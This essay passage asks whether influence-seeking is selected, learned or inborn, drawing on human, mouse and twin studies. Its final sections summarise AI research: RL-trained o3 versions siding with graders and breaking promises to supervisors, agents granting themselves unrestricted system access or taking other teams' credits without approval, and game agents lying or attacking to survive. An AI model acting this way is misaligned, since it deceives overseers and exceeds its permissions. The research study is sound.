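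The remaining possibility is that power brings out traits people already had. The researchers had measured honesty with a personality questionnaire weeks in advance. More honest leaders chose the antisocial option less often at first, but gaining power worsened their conduct about as much as other leaders'. But the effect of power on the growth in antisocial choices was more than twice as large for leaders whose testosterone, measured from saliva before the game, was one standard deviation above the average as for those one standard deviation below it.

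Because power was assigned at random, hormones do not explain why the powerful leaders behaved worse on average. The comparison between leaders with high and low testosterone is less secure, since their hormone levels were not randomly assigned. Men in the sample had more than five times as much testosterone as women, so this comparison is partly between men and women. Bendahan and colleagues got essentially the same result when they allowed for sex in two different ways, but other differences linked to testosterone could still explain it.

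Under either reading, both experiments show how people use power, not whether they pursue it. The leaders had not asked for their positions, and they received extra followers regardless of what they did. A leader who takes 250 points has used her position to get money, but she might have turned down a fourth follower who brought her no money. The same caution applies to experiments that give language models unequal power in a game.

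### Mice that won with help

Animal experiments can manipulate winning more directly. In the tube test, two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends, and the one that backs out loses. Within a cage, the results are usually stable enough to rank every mouse. *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) identified neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that fired when a mouse made an effort in the tube. Activating this region made mice win immediately, and inhibiting it made them lose.

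Low-ranking mice given stimulation won 90% of the time against mice that normally beat them, according to Zhejiang University. Once the stimulation stopped, only mice that had won often enough kept their new rank, and the rest fell back to their old one. Winning in the tube also made mice more combative in another contest, over the one warm corner of a cage with an ice-cold floor.

The lasting gains depended on a connection from the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain, to the prefrontal region. Repeated winning left this connection stronger for some time, as *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* describes. Researchers can also raise a mouse's rank by strengthening the connection with rapid stimulation, or lower the rank by weakening the connection with slow stimulation, according to *Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance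 behavior*.

Selection cannot explain these results, because the experimenters decided which mice would win. The mice also did not learn to compete from nothing. They already had the pathway, and behavior that establishes rank appears early in a mouse's life, as *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit* notes. These mice inherited the machinery for dominance, and winning changed how strongly it worked, so the explanation includes both reinforcement and a prior drive.

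The mice also come closer to the pursuit of influence than the Swiss leaders do. A mouse that wins in the tube and then contests the warm corner carries its assertiveness into a new situation, much as the claims manager did when she went from asking for staff to talking her way onto committees. The Transmitter's *Synaptic changes shape winning mice into bullies* reports on other work in which mice that repeatedly beat their opponents grew more aggressive, which helped them win later fights. Buser's students, by contrast, did not aim higher after winning. They could work out what a win implied for the next task, which a mouse probably cannot do.

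Losing seems to work partly through different neurons than winning. *The loser's brain*, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), describes how Mao-Ting Hsu, Jeffery Wickens and colleagues there matched mice of equal rank from different cages. One mouse in each dominant pair had to lose, and one in each subordinate pair had to win. Dominant mice that lost then fell in rank in their home cage, and subordinate mice that won rose.

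Hsu and colleagues next destroyed the cholinergic interneurons, a type of cell, in the dorsomedial striatum, a region involved in flexible decisions. The abstract of their paper, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Social Brain*, reports that dominant mice then lost less rank after a defeat, but the effect of winning did not change. They had not assigned the wins at random, so the losers may already have been slightly weaker, but that would not explain why removing these cells affected only the response to losing.

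OIST suggests the difference may mean that mice learn from winning through reward, but after a defeat decide how to behave in a changed situation. If so, a defeat might not erase what a mouse learned from earlier wins. The experiment used only male mice, and researchers know little about the corresponding circuits in people.

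## Paying to keep control, and the case for an inborn status motive

A mouse that wins the warm corner of a cold cage gets warm, and a leader who uses her power over her followers' pay gets money. If people also want control for its own sake, we would expect them to keep it when it brings them nothing else, and even when they have to give something up to do so.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured that cost in an experiment with students in Zurich. One participant, the principal, began with the right to decide and could keep it or hand it to another, the agent. Whoever held the right chose between two versions of a project, one usually better for the principal and the other for the agent. That person also chose and paid for an effort level from 0 to 100, which was the percentage chance that the project would succeed. In the simplest games,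 an effort of 40 cost 16 points and an effort of 60 cost 36.

Handing over the decision meant that the agent paid for the effort, but he would pick the version he preferred and might not try very hard.

The researchers asked the principal for the lowest effort at which she would let the agent decide, because a plain yes or no would have depended on how hard she expected him to work. The agent chose his effort without knowing her minimum, and he got the decision only if he met it. Her best strategy was to name the effort at which keeping the decision and handing it over seemed equally good to her. Any other minimum could leave her keeping a decision she would rather hand over, or handing over one she would rather keep.

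### What a high minimum costs

In one game, the principal earned 220 points for success under her preferred version, 190 for success under the agent's, and 100 for failure under either. Suppose she cares only about her average payoff. If she keeps the decision, her best effort is 60, and she averages 136 points after subtracting the cost of that effort. If the agent decides, each point of his effort adds one percentage point to her chance of earning an extra 90 points, so she averages 100 + 0.9 × his effort. The two averages are equal when his effort is 40.

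| Who decides | Effort | If the project succeeds | If it fails | Principal's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | 60 | 184 | 64 | 136 |
| Agent | 40 | 190 | 100 | 136 |
| Agent | 65 | 190 | 100 | 158.5 |

A principal who doesn't value control for its own sake should therefore set her minimum at 40. If she sets it at 65, she is treating an average of 136 points with the decision as equal to an average of 158.5 without it, so control itself must be worth 22.5 points to her, or about 17% of 136. The higher minimum can also lose her points. If the agent had planned an effort of 50, she would keep the decision and average 136 points, when she would have averaged 145 by letting him decide.

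People care about risk as well as average payoffs, so a cautious principal might hand over the decision more readily because she dislikes the 40% chance of ending up with 64 points. To account for this, the researchers turned each principal's choices into pairs of lotteries in a second part of the experiment. One lottery in each pair had the payoffs she would face if she kept the decision, and the other had the payoffs she would face if the agent only just met her minimum. For each lottery, she stated the smallest certain payment she would accept instead.

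Nothing in this part mentioned agents or delegation. The principals saw 20 lotteries in random order, and the researchers did not tell them that the lotteries came from their own earlier choices. Each lottery still affected another participant's pay, so both generosity and caution could influence choices in both parts of the experiment. If only generosity and caution determined a principal's minimum, she should value the two lotteries in a pair equally. If she values the control lottery at 130 points and the delegation lottery at 152, the 22-point difference is what control was worth to her in the first part.

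On average, the principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries. Of the 69 principals, 83% put a positive value on control and 16% a negative one. The average value of control was positive in all ten games and roughly doubled when the payoffs doubled, so it rose with the stakes rather than reflecting a small fixed pleasure in deciding. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment in Cologne with 60 principals, in a paper with the same title, and found an average of 17.0%.

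The size of the premium depends on how one measures it. The lotteries' average payoffs differed by only 7.1%. This figure probably understates the value of control, because keeping the decision was often the riskier choice. A cautious person who placed no value on control would give up some average payoff to reduce risk, which would make the difference negative.

### A taste or a mistake

The premium does not seem to come from feeling luckier when throwing the dice oneself, as some gamblers do. When Bartling and colleagues let the principals pay to roll the dice that settled their payoffs, 91% would pay nothing. Principals who were more averse to losses did not put a higher value on control either.

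A mistaken rule of thumb is harder to dismiss. A principal might insist that the agent work as hard as she would. In the example above, she would then set her minimum at 60 instead of 40 and appear to value control at 18 points, though she was only asking for equal effort. In the four games where the agent's version paid her much less than her own, her best effort equals the correct minimum, so the rule would produce no premium. The principals valued control less in those games but still valued it, so the rule can explain only part of the premium.

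Those four games also had the sharpest conflict of interest between principal and agent. If the principals had enjoyed imposing their will, we would expect them to value control most where the agent wanted something different. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people are more comfortable making a decision that also suits the other person.

In another version of the Cologne experiment, 30 pairs of people played the principal together and had to agree on every choice through an online chat. Their average premium for control was 17.6%, close to that of individuals. It was only 8.6% in the 21 pairs where neither person felt excluded or gave up arguing, and 38.7% in the other nine. Perhaps pairs who talked things through corrected each other's mistakes, which would mean that part of the usual 17% is error. But Buffat and colleagues sorted the pairs by what they said after the experiment, so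 the gap may also arise because people who cling to control have trouble agreeing with a partner.

### Power over others, or doing it oneself

A principal may want to keep a decision to affect the agent's pay (power), to avoid depending on the agent's choices (independence) or to carry out her own plan (self-reliance). Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated these three motives in an experiment in France and Japan, analyzing the choices of 274 principals.

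Some principals faced a human agent, as in Zurich. Others faced a computer program that represented no one, so keeping the decision gave them neither power over another person nor independence from one. A third group faced a program that decided on behalf of a person who could only wait for the result. These principals could have power over that person, but no one else's choices could affect the principals.

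| Who would decide instead of the principal | Motives for keeping control | Value of control in France (points) | Value of control in Japan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Self-reliance, power and independence | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A program acting for a person | Self-reliance and power | 42.4 | 31.4 |
| A program acting for nobody | Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |

The value of power (the second row minus the third) was 5.9 points in France and −9.5 in Japan. The value of independence (the first row minus the second) was −1.1 points in France and −12.1 in Japan. Only self-reliance was clearly different from zero. It accounts for about 88% of the French total, power for 14% and independence for −3%. Such shares make little sense in Japan, because self-reliance alone was worth more than twice the total. The Japanese principals were less attached to a decision when another person was involved.

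The French result does not rule out a modest taste for power, since the margin of error on the 5.9 points is about 12 points either way. The power was also slight, because participants could only influence a stranger's pay for a few minutes, without the recognition that a senior job brings. Ferreira and colleagues caution that people may value power more when it comes with status. They also mention a differently designed experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel, in which people valued independence but, again, not power.

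A premium that remains when no other person is involved also fits the rule of thumb described earlier, because a principal can demand that a program, like a person, be as likely to succeed as she is.

A preference for self-reliance would explain why the claims manager insists on approving settlements that her deputy could approve just as well. That is also influence-seeking, but the preference doesn't explain the 15 surplus employees or her vote on other departments' software. Every principal in these experiments also started with the right to decide, so the results show what people will give up to keep control but don't test whether they would give up as much to gain more.

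### Wanted for itself, but not necessarily inborn

The principals were students, so years of rising through an organization cannot explain why most of them valued control. Calculation cannot explain it either, unless they made mistakes. They may have had an inborn taste for control or learned it before the experiment.

People can learn to want something for its own sake. Nobody is born wanting banknotes, yet many adults enjoy having more money than they will ever spend. Similarly, a 22-year-old may come to enjoy choosing because she has usually been happier with courses, friends and summer jobs she chose herself than with those other people chose for her. In the laboratory, her decisions would look the same as those of someone born enjoying choice.

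The participants in these experiments could not learn that control was costing them money, because they didn't see their results until the end of the session. Researchers could test this better by running hundreds of rounds over several weeks and telling the principals after each one how much they had lost by keeping the decision. If the principals still paid to keep control, simple habit would be a less likely explanation. If they stopped, we still couldn't be sure their taste for control had been learned, because they might just have become better at the game.

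Researchers could also compare people with different histories. If the taste for control is learned, it should be weaker in people whose own choices have seldom worked out well or seldom made a difference. The similar value that university students in France and Japan place on self-reliance is only weak evidence that the taste is inborn, because students in both countries have usually done well by relying on their own work.

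Bartling and colleagues don't settle where the taste for control comes from. They mention psychological theories that treat power or autonomy as an innate need, but also the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to their own plans. On that view, the same result may be worth more to someone who chose it.

### The case for a status motive

The best-known argument for an inborn drive concerns status. Cameron Anderson, who led the study of disagreeable graduates, reviewed the evidence with Hildreth and Howland in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (2015). They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give someone who seems able to help them reach their goals. Power, by contrast, is control over resources and punishments. A supervisor who owes his job to a relative may have plenty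 of power but very little status.

The review left out studies of dominance, meaning influence gained through fear, and notes that few scholars, if any, believe people have a fundamental need to intimidate others. So even if the argument is entirely right, it shows only that people want others to look up to them, which is not quite the same as wanting control. The two are connected because people with high status get more say in joint decisions.

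Anderson and colleagues set four tests for a fundamental motive. The last column below shows whether a learned motive could also pass each test.

| Test | Some of the evidence | Could a learned motive pass? |
|---|---|---|
| It affects long-term well-being and health | Across several kinds of groups, people with higher status reported greater well-being (a standardized coefficient of 0.45) | Yes, if status keeps bringing advantages |
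| It drives many kinds of behavior | People watch their standing closely and prefer groups in which they rank higher | Yes, if status pays in many situations |
| It does not derive from another motive | Status predicted well-being even among people who felt equally accepted | Yes, unless researchers also rule out the other things status brings |
| It is universal | Feeling respected went with greater well-being in every region of a study covering 123 countries | Yes, if status pays everywhere |

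Some of this is good evidence that status matters to people. For example, MBA students reported their status during their studies and again after starting work, and their happiness rose or fell with their status. Lasting differences in how cheerful people are would not produce that pattern, although students who became happier for some other reason might also have felt more respected.

The study of 123 countries had more than 60,000 participants, but it is less closely tied to rank. It measured whether people felt that others treated them with respect and whether they were proud of something. Unlike high rank, respect can be given to everyone in a village, and a person may suffer from contempt without wanting to be in charge.

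None of the four tests separates an inborn motive from a learned one. Anderson and colleagues say that even readers who reject evolutionary arguments should expect a widespread desire for status, because every human group has differences in status and people at the top get more attention, privileges and influence. That amounts to an explanation by reinforcement. The desire for status could be universal because status is rewarded everywhere, just as children everywhere learn to keep their hands out of fire because fire burns everywhere.

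Evolution could have given people an inborn drive for status. In many social animals, rank brings better access to food and mates, and in small-scale human societies men of higher status tend to have more children. If that was also true of our ancestors, and a tendency to seek status was heritable, the tendency would have spread. But natural selection could also have led people to seek status by giving them a more general ability, such as learning to want whatever leads to food, allies and mates. People would then come to want status in any society where it brought those things. The mice in the tube had a more specific mechanism, an inherited circuit for dominance that winning strengthened, but researchers have not shown that ambition in people works the same way.

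### Societies that hold down would-be rulers

Places where seeking control brings no benefit would help distinguish an inborn drive from a learned one. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that many small foraging societies come close to this. Their members mock a man who boasts or gives orders, ignore him if he persists, and in extreme cases expel or kill him. A good hunter can earn respect in such a group, but he risks losing it if he tries to use it to command others.

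If people sought control only because it had been rewarded, we would expect attempts at domination to become rare in such societies. But their members still need to guard against domination, so the impulse seems to keep coming back. This favors the view that the drive exists before any reward.

However, a group of 40 adults needs a defense against bullies even if only one or two people in each generation would like to rule it. The custom is therefore evidence only that some people have the impulse. Those few may have learned it, since a child can get her way by bullying smaller children long before adults start to punish her for it. The custom could equally reflect an inborn dislike of taking orders, which everyone else seems to share.

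If ridicule and disobedience can keep these societies fairly equal for generations, an inborn wish for control does not lead to hierarchy by itself. When a company lets managers enlarge their departments without challenge, the lack of challenge is part of the explanation, along with any such wish.

### Twins who lead

Studies of twins seem to offer more direct evidence that ambition is inborn. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more, the extra resemblance is usually attributed to genes. A simple formula turns it into heritability, the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences:

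heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If the correlation in holding leadership positions were 0.30 for identical twins and 0.15 for fraternal twins, heritability would be twice the difference, or 30%. This formula assumes that identical twins do not have more similar experiences than fraternal twins for reasons other than their genes. If identical twins choose the same careers because they spend more time together, or because people treat them more alike, the formula overestimates heritability.

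Arvey, Rotundo and colleagues (2006), in *The determinants of leadership role occupancy*, studied 119 pairs of identical and 94 pairs of fraternal male twins, born in Minnesota and aged about 37. The men reported the highest managerial position they had held and whether they had led any professional associations. The researchers attributed 30% of the differences in leadership to genes and the rest to influences that twins did not share, such as luck and separate experiences at work. With so few pairs, the simple formula for estimating the genetic share, which doubles the difference between the identical and fraternal twins' correlations, would have a margin of error of about 50 percentage points either way. Models that assume family upbringing has no effect give narrower ranges.

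Other samples give similar figures, which makes the estimate more credible. In *Born to Lead?*, De Neve, Mikhaylov and colleagues (2010) used an American survey of young people to estimate the heritability of supervising others at work at 24%. They also linked supervising to one variant of a gene for a nerve-cell receptor.

Song, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger search in *Genetics, leadership position, and well-being*, comparing the DNA of 248,640 British adults, about 17% of whom had managerial or supervisory jobs. They identified nine variants associated with holding such a job, but the earlier variant was not among them. Common genetic variants together accounted for only 3 to 9% of the differences in who held these jobs. Rare variants and combinations of genes may explain part of the gap between this figure and the 30% from twin studies, but the twin estimate may also be too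 high.

Song and colleagues then combined the variants into a single score and tested it on other people. The score explained 0.04% of the differences in who held a leadership position, beyond age and sex. People in the top fifth of scores had 22% higher odds of being leaders than people in the bottom fifth. If 16% of the bottom fifth were leaders, about 19% of the top fifth would be. Earlier research on education and intelligence had already identified the strongest of the nine variants, so some of the genetic influence on leadership may have little to do with wanting to lead.

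### What heritability leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of heritability could not show whether everyone is born with a drive for control, because heritability concerns only the differences between people. For example, genes give humans ten fingers, but most of the variation in how many fingers adults have is due to accidents. The number of fingers therefore has low heritability, even though having ten is clearly inborn.

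The same arithmetic applies to influence-seeking. Suppose influence-seeking scores in a firm have a variance of 100, and genetic differences account for 30 of it, so heritability is 30%. An inborn drive that raised everyone's score equally would not change these figures or either term of the Price equation.

A heritability of 30% gives some support to selection, because it implies that people who become leaders differed from others before they had the job. But the difference need not be a wish for influence. If firms preferred to promote tall people, genes for height would make leadership heritable even if tall and short employees were equally ambitious. Arvey and colleagues found that the genetic influences on leading overlapped with those on two personality traits, social potency (a liking for influencing others) and achievement. This links the genetic evidence more closely to ambition,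 but they could not establish that genes affected leadership through these traits.

Experience also affects who leads. *A sociogenomic perspective on neuroscience in organizational behavior* describes a twin study in which work experience explained 17% of the differences in who held leadership roles, independently of genes. In another twin study, leading in high school changed how strongly genes influenced leadership at work.

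Genes can also act through rewards, because a child who inherits an outgoing temperament may get more practice and praise as a leader than her quieter sister. When Rasmussen, Stritch and colleagues followed 1,079 pairs of Danish twins for ten years, genes came to explain more of the differences in who held leadership roles as the twins grew older. The researchers suggest that people increasingly move into jobs that suit their predispositions. Reinforcement could have the same effect if small inherited differences led to different rewards, which then widened those differences. A twin study would count the whole result as genetic, including the part that people learned.

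## Language models before and after training by reward

Developers save copies of a language model as training goes on, so researchers can compare a copy from before reinforcement learning (RL) with one from after it. This is close to seeing how the same person would have turned out in a different career, which nobody can do. The two copies share the same history up to the start of RL, so if they behave differently, selection between individuals cannot be the reason.

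RL is never the only influence, though, because pretraining on human text comes first. To predict the next page of a novel about an ambitious courtier, or the minutes of a quarrel over next year's budget, a model has to learn how people pursue rank and resources. It also learns how monks and contented librarians behave. So even before RL, a model can imitate people who seek power, along with many other kinds of people. This ability doesn't amount to a motive, but it gives RL power-seeking behavior to strengthen.

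Studies of this process measure three different things. Selfish play means taking more for oneself in a game with fixed rules. Reward-seeking means pursuing what the grader rewards, even where users or developers want something else. Influence-seeking means acting to gain or keep control beyond what the task needs. A model may do either of the first two without seeking influence, for example by keeping all the money in a game that gives it no control over anything, or by obediently following its grader's every preference.

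### A model rewarded for defecting

Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, compared one model before and after RL. They rewarded it for its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Its opponent was cooperative, and the model learned to defect. In a typical version of the game, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, a player who always defects earns 50 points, compared with 30 for one who always cooperates.

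The researchers then tested both versions on three tasks that were not part of the training. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. The second task was a series of choices between ways of splitting money with someone else, and the third was a narcissism questionnaire. The version trained by RL was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original.

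This is good evidence that rewarding one kind of conduct can change conduct elsewhere, which the learning account of the claims manager requires. It is less clear which part of the training caused the change. Perhaps any long training for points leads a model to treat later questions as games to win. The best way to check would be to train a second copy against an opponent that punished defection, so that cooperating earned more points, and see whether that copy became more generous.

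What RL teaches in such games depends on how researchers set them up. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training several models together with ordinary RL can be enough to make cooperation fail. A different method, which accounts for how each player's moves affect what the others learn, produced tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates unless the other has just defected.

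Learned behavior also doesn't always spread as far as it did for Jiao and colleagues. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models that learned to exploit loopholes in four training games, for instance by tampering with an exposed score. Some of these exploits carried over to other tasks, but only partly. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat for reward and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments, but otherwise changed very little. The dictator game may have been an easy case for transfer, since it is another decision about how many points to keep.

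None of the tests Jiao and colleagues used lets a player gain more control. In the dictator game, the dictator already has full control and can only choose how much money to take.

### Four versions of o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. All four came from one RL run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

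Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behavior because a model that follows the grader acts the same as one that follows the developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore had to teach each version of o3 that the grader rewarded something different from what the developers wanted. Models often recognize a prompt that says this as a test, so the researchers instead trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals.

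One copy of a model learns from documents stating that OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. A second copy of the same version learns the reverse. If the first copy then uses single quotation marks much more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's. The documents include an opposing preference because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

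The researchers did this for three harmless coding habits and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Each of the six pairs of authorities needed two copies per habit, so every version of o3 took 36 copies. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader over each of the other authorities grew from the earliest version to the latest. Preferences among the other three changed much less. If later versions had simply absorbed all the documents better, we would expect those preferences to have grown too. The increase in siding with the grader was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

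In a further test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
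|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

For the early version, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded finishing. For the late version, they were almost 70 times as high. When the late version had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early one did, so it had become more dependent on the grader rather than simply more dishonest. It was also much more sensitive than the early version to what the grader rewarded in a second test, about falsifying reports to a regulator.

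The late version was also more capable and had learned to reason for longer, so it may have been better at recalling the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and concluded that none could account for the results. But they had no equally long run for comparison in which following the grader brought no advantage, so the results don't show whether other RL runs would have the same effect.

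The team also applied its method to models that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward, and the results support the same reading. The gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points for a cheating version of the open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For a cheating version of Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives a simple example of reward-seeking. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of text showed that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. That answer gave the model no control over anyone. A model might follow its grader as an end in itself, or to avoid modification and gain influence later, and the measure counts both by design. The growth in reward-seeking could therefore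 have occurred with or without an increase in influence-seeking.

### A rise and a fall in OLMo-3

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for something closer to influence-seeking. They tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, on the InstrumentalEval benchmark. Its 76 written scenarios give a model chances to avoid shutdown, break into computer systems, copy itself, hide its behavior, pretend to share its developers' aims or deceive people. The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each answer contained reasoning of this kind.

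OLMo-3 first learned to imitate worked examples. Its developers then used preference training, which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. After that, they applied RL, using automatic checks of answers in areas such as mathematics and programming.

| Stage of training | Scenarios with such reasoning, out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38% |
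| RL, step 200 | 35 | 46% |
| RL, step 600 | 24 | 32% |
| RL, step 1,375 | 13 | 17% |
| Final version | 9 | 12% |

As with the German managers, the answer depends on when the measurements stop. Compared with the first version, the behavior had nearly doubled by step 200 but halved by the end.

Much of the increase came before RL began. Over all of RL, the number of scenarios fell from 29 to 9. The peak at step 200 may be partly luck, since the versions tested just before and after it scored 34% and 38%. The judgments behind the peak are also doubtful, because Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the same answers at step 200. GPT-4o flagged close to half of the answers, so a second judge labelling them at random would have agreed about as often.

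The fall is better supported. Between the first version and the last, the model stopped producing such reasoning in 13 scenarios and started in 3. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. The two judges also agreed on 88% of the final version's answers. In preliminary results for a larger OLMo-3 model, the share fell from 36% after imitation training to 22% at the end of training.

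The test might exaggerate the fall because the researchers cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. RL of this kind often makes models reason for longer, so more of the later answers may have ended before the model settled on a plan.

OLMo-3 earned reward for correct answers, and there is no sign that gaining control would have earned it more. Similarly, an accountant who gets bonuses only for correct sums has no particular reason to seek influence. The results from Alparslan and colleagues are therefore evidence that RL does not automatically increase such behavior, but we can infer little from them about RL in settings where influence helps.

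### Comparing different models

Many studies compare finished models that had more RL with others that had less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses cooperation games to compare OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, and reasoning models from Google and DeepSeek with those companies' non-reasoning models. The pairs differ in more than RL, because a reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers and may also have learned from different examples.

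In another part of the same research, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o reason step by step, or reflect on its answer, before deciding how much to contribute to a group fund. This changes how much the model reasons without changing its training, so the two effects can be separated. If reasoning alone makes a model less generous, a gap between o1 and GPT-4o need not come from what RL rewarded.

### How often finished models seek influence

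*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measured influence-seeking directly in seven models that worked as administrators of a simulated Linux computer. It defines power-seeking as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned task requires, which is very close to the definition used for the claims manager. In one task, the model has to create an account that can only read certain files. A model that also gives itself unrestricted access without a password has gone beyond the task, like a manager who hires 28 people when she needs 13.

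The researchers had each model do ten tasks in a single conversation and repeated this ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks across all models. A judge model flagged 51 tasks (1.8%), and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. They also checked a sample of the unflagged tasks, found no mistakes and assumed there were none in the rest.

After correction, the rates were 0% for Grok 4 Fast, 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 0.3% and 1.5% for the other five models. Gemini's rate may be too high because it could see a list of upcoming tasks and sometimes started the next one without instructions, which looks more like confusion about the task than an attempt to gain influence.

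A low rate could also mean that the judge missed cases. As a positive control, the researchers instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and to continue despite signals to stop, and the judge flagged all 40 of these runs. The judge can therefore detect some cases, but this doesn't show that it would detect a small, unannounced attempt to gain access. Another limitation is that the judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro.

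Two of the conditions included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. The judge flagged 1% of tasks with that warning alone and 2% with no warning. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by going back to repair earlier tasks, and wrote openly that it was trying to get above 70%. Task difficulty seemed to matter more. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer, although the longer tasks also gave the model at least three times as many chances to misbehave.

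*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) also found low rates, using office-like tasks with an official route and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team is running out of money for cloud computing. The model can cut back services and ask for more funds, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Ten models used such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86.

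The models used shortcuts 15.7 percentage points more often when the official route was blocked. Telling them that success was critical had no comparable effect. This looks more like calculation than a desire for control, because the models mostly took resources when they could not finish the task without them. Some of these cases are misbehavior but not influence-seeking by the strict definition, because the model broke a rule to get the credits its task needed and gathered no surplus.

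Neither benchmark can show what RL contributed, because both tested models only after pretraining, RL and any safety training. Several of the models' developers have since released more capable ones, so the rates may be out of date.

### Unequal power in a simulated commons

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave some agents more power than others. Four copies of the same model shared a fund of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, every agent could take up to $30, and whatever remained then doubled, up to $120. If the four took $60 from a full fund, the remaining $60 doubled and refilled it. If less than $12 remained, the fund collapsed.

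Taking money is tempting because the taker gains one point for every $3 it takes, while each of the four agents, including the taker, loses only a quarter of a point per dollar taken. For each $3 taken, the taker ends up a quarter of a point ahead in that round, and the group loses two points in total.

In the unequal versions, three agents choose first and a leader then sees what they took. A boss has the same $30 limit as everyone else, but a king can take everything that is left. In the last version, the king also tells the others how much the fund contains and may lie. Borah reports detailed results for six models, each of which played every version five times:

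| Version of the game | Runs in which the fund lasted 12 rounds, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Four equals | 27 |
| Boss | 14 |
| King | 7 |
| King who can lie | 4 |

The king and his subjects were the same model with different instructions, so neither selection nor training can explain why they behaved differently. But the king had more he could take, as did the Swiss students who received power by lot, and the game does not measure whether models seek power.

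Some of the kings seem to have planned ahead. In the runs that lasted, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little at first and a large share only in the final round, when they no longer needed to preserve the fund. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what remained and destroyed the fund in the first round. The two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did not stand out as a group. With a king, the fund survived in two of o3's five runs and none of o4-mini's, compared with all five of GPT-4o's and none of GPT-5's.

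### Values from a prompt and survival without one

If a language model acquires a range of human motives in pretraining, a few lines of instruction should be enough to make it act on one of them. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used prompts to strengthen or remove values in a simulated community of 25 agents, all run by GPT-4o. They changed one value at a time, from a set of ten that psychologists use to describe people, such as benevolence, tradition and power. The agents worked in factories, consumed resources to stay alive, and could help or attack one another.

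Removing benevolence or security soon caused the population to collapse, and emphasizing power kept it small. The researchers also saw deception and power-seeking emerge among individual agents. No reward was involved. The same GPT-4o could produce a stable or a collapsing community depending on its instructions, so a model's conduct in one setting is weak evidence of a fixed motive.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) left values out of the prompt and described only the surroundings and the possible actions. Their agents moved around a grid, lost energy with every step and died when it ran out. In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with little energy and no source to replenish it. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked,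 and it shared its energy in 83% of trials.

In another test, the agents had instructions to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when the route led through lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went for the treasure every time despite the poison.

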